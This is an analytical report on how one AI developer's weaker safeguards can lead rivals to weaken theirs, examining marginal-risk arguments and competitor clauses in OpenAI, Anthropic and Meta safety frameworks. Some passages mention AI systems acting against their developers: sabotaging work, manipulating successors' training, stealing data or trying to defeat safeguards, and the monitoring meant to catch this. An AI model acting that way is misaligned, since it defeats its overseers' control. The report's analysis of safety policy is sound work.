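# How one AI developer's weaker safeguards lower the standard for its rivals, and whether the standard can be restored

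## What a baseline reset is and how to recognise one

A baseline reset is a fall in the level of protection that AI developers regard as acceptable, which happens because one developer adopted a lower level first. Companies that build advanced AI largely decide for themselves how much protection to put around their systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a few governments have begun to write some safety practices into law, but most remain voluntary. The companies also watch one another. When one of them releases a system with weaker protections or loosens its safety policy, a rival may come to treat the new level as acceptable and loosen its own.

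### Developers, safeguards and open weights

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets its threshold by computing power instead. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

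A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of severe harm from an AI system. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run filters that catch misuse, guard the model against theft, test it before release, and sometimes promise to pause if the tests go badly. They can roughly measure how well some of these safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its new model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

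A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR. All twelve frameworks describe protections for models in use, but only eight set conditions for halting development. California now requires its large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

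Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet that description. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it initially restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers.

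The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output). Anyone can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading across borders irreversibly, since users can remove the built-in safeguards with relative ease. A company that runs a model on its own computers can quickly switch a filter back on, but one that has published the weights cannot do so for the copies other people hold.

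### Three conditions

Call the developer that moves first A and the other one B. A baseline reset has occurred if

1. A lowers a safeguard;
2. B later lowers a comparable safeguard; and
3. B would not have done so, or not so soon, had A held firm.

A policy change can also lower a safeguard. A developer that withdraws a promise to pause has lowered one even if its product filters stay the same. A newcomer that enters the market with less protection than the established firms also counts as an A, although it never had stronger safeguards. Whether two safeguards are "comparable" is a matter of judgement, but they should at least guard against the same sort of harm. If A stops screening questions about viruses and B shortens its tests for hacking ability, it is hard to treat the two decisions as part of the same decline.

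The words "or not so soon" matter because few safeguards last for ever. Suppose B would have dropped an identity check in two years anyway, but A's example leads B to drop it in two months. The check is then missing for 22 months when it would otherwise have been in place.

An invented case meets all three conditions. Developer A sells an AI research assistant and stops checking who its customers are before giving them advanced help with virology. Developer B has the same check and in January renewed it for another year. In the spring, B loses three laboratory contracts to A, whose service is easier to use, and in June it drops the check. B's January decision is good reason to think it would otherwise have kept the check for the full year.

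The hardest condition to establish is the causal one, that B changed its safeguards because A did. Competition does not always lower safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI risks could arise, points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome, and that anyone who claims an effect has to show it in the specific setting.

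Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had paired participants choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had done so in the previous round. The coefficient in the fullest regressions was a little over 0.6, which means that for players level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after an opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

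That evidence is only suggestive. The experiment's two planned hypotheses, about the size of the risk and people's appetite for it, both failed, and the result about opponents came from exploratory analysis afterwards. The experimenters also did not assign the opponents' moves, so the players were reacting to each other. And participants were choosing between two buttons, without the board, customers or published policy that an AI developer has.

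### How A's decision reaches B

A baseline can reset when B reasons that its safeguard now prevents very little harm, because anyone it turns away can get the same help from A. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what the world already faces. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open-weight release adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also notes that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available, so a developer may well be making the argument without the measurements it needs. OpenAI's framework allows an adjustment on these grounds, under stated conditions.

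B may also believe that its safeguard works well but drop it because keeping it costs too much. Safeguards get in the way of paying customers. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. If A's product does not interrupt customers in this way, some of B's customers will leave. Staff can leave too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes private companies that compete for market share and attract leading researchers with ever-larger pay packages.

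*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition reduces safety testing. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, which improves its own prospects and worsens its rivals'. The rivals then cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, with less testing than any of them would have preferred. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition with a similar diagnosis, which blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

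Finally, A's conduct can change what people regard as normal. Engineers, board members and regulators have few outside standards for judging whether a company's precautions are adequate, so they look at what other companies do. Developers openly borrow from one another. OpenAI writes in its framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. California's law also depends on industry practice, since it requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the consensus weakens, a company can meet that requirement with weaker precautions.

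A single decision can involve more than one of these paths, but they call for different remedies. Good measurements might refute a mistaken argument about harm, but they would not help a company that already knows its safeguard works and is losing customers because of it.

### Four things that look like a reset

Two firms may weaken their safeguards in response to the same customer or government. For example, a health ministry might tell both A and B that its virologists cannot work because the models refuse their questions. A loosens its filter in March and B does so in May. B would have agreed even if A had refused, so this is not a reset. It would be one if B had held out until the ministry mentioned that A had already agreed. Developers have also strengthened safeguards around the same time. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional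 safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Similar test results could explain this without any imitation.

B may have found out for itself that a safeguard is useless. Suppose it runs an old keyword filter for chemical weapons alongside a newer classifier. Its engineers find that the filter blocks many chemistry students and catches nothing the classifier misses, so B removes it, six weeks after A happened to remove a similar one. B would have done this whatever A did. This case resembles the argument about harm, but the safeguard is useless for a different reason. B's filter never added anything to the classifier. If it had been stopping people effectively until A's product gave them an alternative, A would have been the cause.

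An ordinary race in capabilities is different from a baseline reset. If A releases a much stronger model and B brings forward its own release by four months, but keeps the same filters, security and six weeks of testing, neither has lowered a safeguard. The public may still be worse off, because protections that were adequate for a weaker model can be inadequate for a stronger one. If B instead cut its testing to two weeks to meet the new date, it would be lowering a safeguard under competitive pressure, but it would not be following A's example, because A had not lowered its safeguards.

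Pretext is the hardest case to tell apart from a reset. Suppose that in January B's executives decide to save money by cancelling an upgrade to the security around their model's weights. In March A abandons a similar plan, and in April B announces its cancellation and cites A. B had already made its decision, so A's decision changed only B's public justification. But if B's board had twice refused the cut and gave way only when the executives could point to A, the excuse made the cut possible, and B's conduct meets the causal condition through changed norms. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the update "as an excuse" to weaken their own commitments. Whether that would amount to a reset depends on what those companies would have done without the excuse.

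### Evidence that A was the cause

Nobody can observe what B would have done if A had not weakened its safeguards. An outsider has to infer it, usually from four kinds of evidence, each of which is weak on its own.

B's stated reason is the easiest evidence to find. California's law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so there is now a public record of such reasons. But companies choose which reasons to give. B may name A as a pretext, to share the blame, or leave A out because it does not want to admit that it was losing sales. The duty also applies only to changes in the framework, so a company that weakens a filter without materially changing the framework need not explain itself under that provision.

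Timing can rule out a reset if B acted before A gave any sign of moving, but it can't confirm one. The two firms in the health ministry case moved within two months of each other, and roughly the same was true in the virology case.

Internal documents are better evidence, especially those written before A's move that show what B intended at the time. Some should exist. For example, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group must consider the risk from other companies' models, and the safeguards on them, when it judges whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient. The company has committed to documenting the group's reasoning. Outsiders seldom see such documents, and usually only through a leak or a lawsuit, which reveals some and not others. A single memo may also record the view of someone who lost the argument.

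A developer may also invoke a written clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival has relaxed its own. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it makes under its clause, so an invocation would be easy to notice. It would show that B took A's conduct to satisfy the clause, but not that B would otherwise have kept the safeguard, because a company that wanted to relax anyway could use the clause to do it. The absence of an invocation is also weak evidence, since a developer can rewrite its policy instead of using the clause. Williams and Freund count triggering the escape clause among the options that Anthropic had in February 2026 and did not take.

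A convincing case would combine several of these: a dated plan to keep the safeguard, a reversal after A weakened its own, a record citing A's change as the reason, and no customer, law or test result that would have led to the same decision. The case would be stronger if a comparable developer that did not compete with A had kept its safeguard over the same months.

Two questions follow. Do baseline resets happen among frontier developers? And once one has happened, can the developers undo it?

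## Why relaxing can look harmless when a rival has relaxed first

A developer that weakens its safeguards after a rival has done so can honestly believe that it is doing no harm, because the marginal risk of its decision, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, looks close to zero. Absolute risk is the total chance of severe harm from a system, whatever other systems exist. A system can have a high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk, much as leaving a second door unlocked adds little to the chance of a burglary.

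### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose again that developer A has loosened a safeguard and developer B is deciding whether to do the same. B's argument runs as follows.

1. A's system already gives the dangerous help that B's safeguard withholds.
2. People who want that help in order to do harm will get it from A.
3. So B's safeguard prevents very little harm.
4. The safeguard has a cost, for example when it blocks legitimate research.
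5. So B should drop it.

B can test the first premise, because it is a factual claim about two products. The premise holds only if A's model gives the same help that B's safeguard withholds. If B's model can troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure and A's can only talk about viruses, B's safeguard still withholds help that A's model cannot give. The second premise is harder to check, because the people whose behaviour it describes do not answer surveys. Step 3 follows from the first two only for misuse risk, the risk that a person uses a model to cause severe harm. Step 5 also assumes that A will keep its safeguards relaxed for as long as B does.

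The reasoning is sound in many ordinary cases. A chatbot that refused to list the symptoms of anthrax would protect nobody, because any medical encyclopaedia lists them. A regulator who ignored what people can already find elsewhere would have to treat search engines as a serious danger.

### From open models to rival companies

The idea of marginal risk gained much of its influence in the debate over open-weight models. A policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then turned the idea into a six-step procedure. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already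 in place. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its procedure for assessing the added risk of open models to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects that included email scams and biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. It concluded that these studies were not enough by themselves to show an increase in risk, but it did not conclude that open models were safe.

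"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" works through two examples and reaches opposite conclusions. It finds the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. It finds the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open model adjusted for the purpose made them much easier for non-experts to produce. The second example is a reason for caution about premise 1, because the images were already "available elsewhere" in a sense, and open models still added a great deal of harm by removing the need for skill.

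The low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave software flaws in February 2024 depended on two stated assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By September 2026 OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical for hacking, so that rating needs to be reassessed. More generally, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

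A developer that cites a rival is using the same reasoning with a different comparison. Kapoor and colleagues asked what risk open models add to a world that already has search engines, image editors and closed models. B asks what risk its relaxed product adds when A's is already available. Their procedure permits this comparison, since it allows for "other relevant reference points". But A, unlike an encyclopaedia, might well respond to B's decision, and could cite B the next time it wants to loosen a safeguard.

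### If attackers always choose the weakest system

A simple model shows what the argument gets right and what it leaves out. Assume that people who intend harm always use whichever system gives them the most help. Let *u* be the help a model could give with no safeguards, and *s* the share of that help its safeguards block. Each developer then lets through *u*(1 − *s*), and the misuse risk to the world is the largest of these amounts:

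total misuse risk = the maximum of *u*(1 − *s*) over all developers

The result is an index for comparing situations, not a probability. Suppose A and B have equally capable models, with *u* = 1, and both start by blocking 90% of the dangerous help.

| Situation | A blocks | B blocks | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A relaxes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B follows | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
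| A restores, B does not | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A restores, B never followed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When developer B follows A in relaxing its safeguards, total harm does not change, because the attackers keep using A's system. B's staff could measure everything correctly and still conclude that relaxing was harmless.

B's decision to relax its safeguard does no harm at first, but it removes most of the benefit of A later restoring its own. If A does so, the attackers move to B, and the risk falls only to 0.7. It would have fallen to 0.1 if B had kept its safeguard.

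The same arithmetic that makes relaxing look harmless also makes restoring safeguards alone look nearly useless. In the row where both companies have relaxed, the total is 0.8. If B alone returns to blocking 90%, the total stays at 0.8, because A's system still determines it. If A alone returns, the total falls by 0.1. If both return, it falls by 0.7. A developer that accepted this reasoning when it relaxed will find it just as persuasive when asked to be the first to tighten.

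Measuring marginal risk also obscures each company's responsibility. If B had lowered its safeguards to A's level, the total would be 0.8, and it would stay at 0.8 if either company alone withdrew its product. Each company could truthfully report that its own marginal risk was zero.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses this problem. The company commits to publishing reports on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk that already exists. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report. These rules make the argument visible and harder to use casually, but they do not forbid it.

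The policy defines a marginal risk analysis by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the table, A's 0.8 is avoidable, because A can switch its filter back on. The risk that B's relaxation really adds therefore depends on how likely A is to restore its filter and how quickly B would follow. If there is an even chance that A restores it, and B would not follow, B's decision adds an expected risk of 0.3, which is half of 0.6. If B would restore its own safeguard the same day, the added risk is close to zero.

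B's argument is stronger if A has published its weights, because A cannot then withdraw the help. But the argument covers only the level of help A's model already gives, so it does not justify equally weak safeguards on a stronger model. Suppose B's next model is twice as capable, with *u* = 2, while A's published model stays at 0.8. B can relax to blocking 60% without raising the total, because 2(1 − 0.6) = 0.8. If B copied A and blocked only 20%, it would let through 1.6 and double the world's risk.

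### What real attackers do

The assumption that every attacker finds the weakest system is too favorable to B, because many people use whatever system is at hand. Bengio and colleagues note that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards. They also say that removing a model from popular hosting sites significantly hinders many casual misusers, although determined ones can still find copies.

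Even a modest number of such people changes the result. Suppose 30% of would-be attackers will only use B's product, because they already have an account, and the other 70% go to the weakest system. With A at 0.2 and B still at 0.9, the average help they receive is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.59. If B drops to 0.3, the average rises to 0.77, so the change that seemed harmless gives attackers 0.18 more help on average.

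Attackers also differ in skill and resources. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts them into four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers working on one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter, so the danger comes mostly from the best-equipped attackers. If A's relaxed system is one of these models, the working filter on B's easy-to-use product still keeps help from less well-equipped attackers.

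That protection may not last. The same framework warns that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. Once that happens, A's system becomes a realistic alternative for many more people. The value of B's safeguard before then depends largely on how long this takes.

Two systems are also never exact substitutes. One may be better at chemistry and the other at writing software, and an attacker can use each for the step it does best. The attacker then gets more help than either system gives alone, so taking the maximum understates the risk. One developer's release can also directly weaken another's protections. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. In the model's terms, A's release would lower B's *s* even if B changed nothing,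 which would give B a reason to strengthen its safeguards.

Finally, some safeguards can help catch attackers as well as withhold help from them. OpenAI lists usage monitoring among its protections, saying it can stop or catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. An attacker who tries B first may therefore leave evidence that might not exist if they had gone straight to A. Counting only blocked answers leaves out this benefit.

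Most of these complications make B's safeguard more valuable than the simple model implies. B most needs to know how many of the people it turns away get equivalent help elsewhere, but this is difficult to find out. Bengio and colleagues say that estimating how a release changes later risk is complex and depends on context.

### Loss-of-control risk adds up

The argument is much weaker for loss-of-control risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and causes severe harm. No attacker is choosing between products, so each developer's systems are a separate possible source of disaster, and a rival's carelessness does not reduce the danger from B's own systems.

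Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster over some period. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If one developer relaxes its safeguards and its risk rises to 3%, the total becomes 1 − 0.97 × 0.99³, or 5.9%. The rest of the world bears nearly all of the added risk.

B's move from 1% to 3% adds nearly the same amount to the total whatever the other three have done. It adds 1.94 percentage points when they are at 1% and 1.83 points when they are already at 3%. B's return to 1% also lowers the total by nearly as much when the others stay at 3% as when they are back at 1%. With the others still at 3%, it cuts the total from 11.5% to 9.6%, whereas in the misuse table B's return alone achieved nothing.

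These figures assume that the developers' risks are independent. If all the developers train their models the same way and share a hidden flaw, their systems may fail together, and the total risk will be closer to the largest single risk than to the sum. B's extra risk would also matter less if disaster were nearly certain anyway. If the others already created a 90% chance of disaster, B's two additional percentage points would add only 0.2 points to the total. But a developer that relied on this argument would have to admit that it thought disaster was almost certain.

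Many of the relevant safeguards also work inside a single company. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by AI systems to arise mostly within major AI companies, where the systems could manipulate the training of their successors. It lists monitoring, code review and limits on access among the likely protections. If A stops reviewing the code its models write, code review at B is still as useful as before.

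The literature on marginal risk mostly leaves out loss of control. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside what they called speculative takeover scenarios. Concordia AI and Z.AI excluded loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it worse. Those limits were reasonable for work on open release, but they mean that a developer cannot use that work's conclusions to justify weaker control over its own models. OpenAI distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, but its clause on rivals' releases applies to whole areas of capability.

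Another argument for relaxing does apply here. B might believe that if it slows down, a more careless A will take the lead and create more danger than B avoided. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it warns that the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". In arguing this way, B accepts that the risks add up and predicts how A will behave. Evidence that A's product already gives dangerous answers would not establish that prediction.

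### Ten small steps

In the misuse table, B relaxed but stayed slightly more protective than A. Suppose instead that each new release is slightly riskier than the worst system already available. Bengio and colleagues object that such increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each one looks acceptable. They cite a 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen for this point, whose title begins "Marginal Risk Relative to What?"

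Whether weaker safeguards look harmless depends on the baseline. A fixed baseline is tied to a particular date, while a moving baseline is whatever is available now and so changes with each release. If ten successive releases are each 10% riskier than the one before, each is a small step from the moving baseline, but the last is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as risky as the starting point. A rule that allowed risk to rise no more than 10% above a fixed baseline would stop the second release, which is 21% above it.

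Ten different companies could take those ten steps. An investigator who reviewed any one company's record would find a single 10% increase and a truthful statement that the company had added little to existing risk.

Society's defences may improve in the meantime, which is why Kapoor and colleagues ask how easily people could defend against a new risk. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the ten steps multiply it by about 1.55 instead of 2.6, which is still an increase that nobody would have approved as a single step.

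Rules that do not mention safeguards can also have a moving baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, a release with the same absolute capability comes to qualify for lighter measures, although it could do the same harm. The framework partly corrects for this by advising developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

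Fixed baselines have a problem too, because they become outdated. Suppose a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall already gives novices the help that B's filter blocks. Measured against a 2021 baseline, B's model still adds a great deal of risk, so B must keep a filter that now mainly inconveniences honest users. The fixed baseline shows how much risk has built up since a chosen date, while the moving one shows what B's decision changes today. A developer could publish both figures, and the gap between them would show how far the standard had slipped.

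### How three companies word the comparison

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each had to choose a baseline, and small differences in how they word it determine whether a rival's release can change the result of the comparison.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI also requires that a danger be "net new" before it tracks the area closely. A danger is net new if people could not cause the harm with existing tools (2021 is again the example) and without access to frontier AI. Excluding frontier AI is as important as the date, because rivals' dangerous models do not count as existing tools, however many are released.

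After OpenAI decides whether a model counts as dangerous, its Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models when it judges the safeguards. A rival's release cannot stop a model from counting as dangerous, but it can shift the baseline for how much protection the group thinks the model needs.

Anthropic uses a later date in the July 2026 version of its policy. A system crosses the policy's threshold for help with developing new biological or chemical weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is also fixed, but it includes models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI's 2021 baseline leaves out. Anthropic's threshold for help with known types of weapon has no date. A system crosses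 it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and the evaluators have to decide what to compare that help with.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework set its thresholds by what a model would "uniquely enable", a test Meta has since changed. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests of this sort as part of an approach that starts from the outcomes a company considers intolerable. Read literally, the word "uniquely" creates the strictest kind of moving baseline. If developer A's model can already help someone carry out an attack, an equally dangerous model from developer B does not uniquely enable it. If the two models were identical and released a week apart, the second would get a lower risk rating only because the first was already available.

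Meta announced a replacement test on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new test, in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's threat scenarios. More than one model can contribute substantially to the same attack, so a rival's release no longer automatically takes Meta's model out of the category.

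The new phrase does not specify what a model's contribution is measured against. Meta also compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', to anticipate risks and decide what to test. That use is fine, but if evaluators measured a model's contribution only by how far it exceeds the reference class, they would bring back the moving baseline that the new wording removed.

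## Policy clauses that allow weaker safeguards after a rival's release

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a developer change its safeguards in response to another developer's actions. OpenAI has one in section 4.3 of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The clause turns the argument from marginal risk into a procedure, with a triggering event and three conditions OpenAI must meet before relaxing its safeguards.

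### How OpenAI's clause works

The triggering event is that another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that such a system could significantly raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if

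1. it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it acknowledges the adjustment publicly; and
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

The clause covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

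Suppose a rival releases a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and users can get past its refusals with a few minutes of rephrasing. OpenAI's staff reproduce the failure and conclude that anyone who fails OpenAI's identity check could get the same help from the rival. OpenAI would comply with the clause if it then announced that it was dropping the identity check, kept its stronger refusals, and published a comparison of the two products.

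The wording also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released, although the summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only releases. Attackers cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it, so its existence does little to make OpenAI's safeguards redundant.

OpenAI also did not tie the adjustment to the rival's level of capability. A rival's release of a model with High capability in cybersecurity could therefore lead OpenAI to reconsider the protections on its own Critical model. The only part of the clause that should prevent this is the requirement not to raise overall risk, since the rival's model could not do the same damage.

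The clause may even let OpenAI relax its promise to stop development. The safeguard guidelines for Critical models instruct the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate protections, and the clause could apply to this halt if it counts as one of the safeguards OpenAI requires. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair account of how far the clause might extend, but it leaves out the clause's conditions.

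### Where the clause came from and who applies it

The clause seems to have been new in April 2025. OpenAI's list of changes from the previous version includes its approach to maintaining safeguards if another actor releases a High or Critical system. In the same entry, OpenAI says it is clarifying its focus on marginal risk, which suggests its staff already thought in these terms.

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the December 2023 version as limiting deployment and development according to a model's level of risk. Goldman and Kahn note that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so even under the old rules OpenAI could release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to lower the standard for those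 safeguards in response to a rival's conduct.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve for one year, and its chair. A board committee can look into a decision, and the board can reverse it, but OpenAI does not need the board's approval beforehand.

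The people who would gain commercially from an adjustment therefore also judge whether the company has met the conditions for it. This is common in voluntary policies, but it makes the quality of the internal review very important. OpenAI has not specified which of its staff would examine a rival's system. The obvious candidates are its Preparedness specialists, whose status came into dispute in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described their work as divided among existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

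### The route that needs no announcement

OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary decisions. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group's review of safeguards includes the "baseline risk from other deployments." The group judges this risk by looking at other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them.

None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies here. The group does not have to confirm anything rigorously, and OpenAI does not have to stay ahead of the rival or announce that the rival's model affected the result. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind its decision and any other decisive context, but it may summarise or redact this to protect safety or its intellectual property. A rival's model can also influence a decision without being decisive.

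Suppose the group thinks the remaining risk from a new model is slightly too high, but recommends release because two rivals already offer similar help with weaker filters. OpenAI has not adjusted any requirement, so it has no reason to invoke section 4.3. Yet OpenAI releases the model with less protection than the group would have demanded if those rivals had not released theirs.

The same review can lead to stronger safeguards. If a rival's model is good at finding software flaws and OpenAI's is good at turning them into working attacks, the rival's release makes OpenAI's model more dangerous, and a careful group would ask for more protection. Outsiders cannot tell how often the review leads to stronger or weaker safeguards. OpenAI could fix this with little effort by reporting, for every major release, whether other companies' models changed its view of which safeguards were sufficient.

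### Who measures the rival

OpenAI itself judges a rival's safeguards, and it would usually have to do so from outside the company. Refusals are the easiest safeguard to test, because anyone with an account can attack a product and count the successes. Other safeguards are much harder to observe. OpenAI's own list of ways to measure protection includes how long a company takes to fix a known jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals), how many accounts a tester can open without detection, and how reliably human reviewers act on an alarm. An outsider can estimate some of these, but would need the rival's records to measure them properly. The same is true of the security around a rival's weights.

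A developer can use a rival's safety report to judge its safeguards only if the rival has published one. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that developers were releasing models well before they published the documentation they had promised, or without publishing it at all. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. A competitor that assumed the missing report meant that OpenAI had no safeguards could have used the release as an excuse to weaken its own safeguards.

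OpenAI's commitment to "rigorously confirm" is therefore hard to meet, if OpenAI means it. OpenAI could fairly easily show that a rival's refusals are weak, but to show that the rival lacks comparable safeguards overall, it would need evidence that the rival is unlikely to hand over.

### What counts as a meaningful increase

OpenAI gives no figure for how much added risk its clause allows. Suppose an adjustment adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, or five expected deaths a year. OpenAI might consider that small compared with the danger the rival has already created, while a health minister might consider it intolerable, and nothing in the clause would settle the disagreement.

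As worded, the test is whether OpenAI's own adjustment raises overall risk, so the increase that the rival caused does not count. The baseline therefore moves, and a long series of adjustments could pass the test one at a time.

Even so, a strict reading of these clauses would rule out many cuts to safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a rival released a model as good at hacking as Astra without such monitoring, OpenAI could save a lot of money by dropping its own. But the system looks for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself, such as stealing data or trying to defeat its safeguards. The rival's lack of monitoring would not reduce that danger inside OpenAI, so dropping the system would raise overall risk and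 fail the test.

OpenAI could more easily justify relaxing a safeguard against misuse by customers. For example, Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. If the people behind those accounts could get equal help from the rival, OpenAI could argue that the extra refusals no longer prevented much harm. The condition therefore works best if the company assesses each safeguard separately, based on whom it protects against, because a single judgement about "cybersecurity" would mix the two cases.

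### What OpenAI would have to disclose

OpenAI must acknowledge any adjustment to its safeguards, but it has set no deadline. It also has not promised to name the rival, describe the evidence or list the safeguards it has changed, so one sentence in a long technical document might meet this requirement.

The clause would be more useful if it required OpenAI to name the rival in its notice. The rival could then dispute the finding or fix the problem, and either response might leave OpenAI with less reason to relax its own safeguards. The requirement could also deter OpenAI from invoking the clause on thin evidence, since accusing a named competitor of recklessness would then be awkward.

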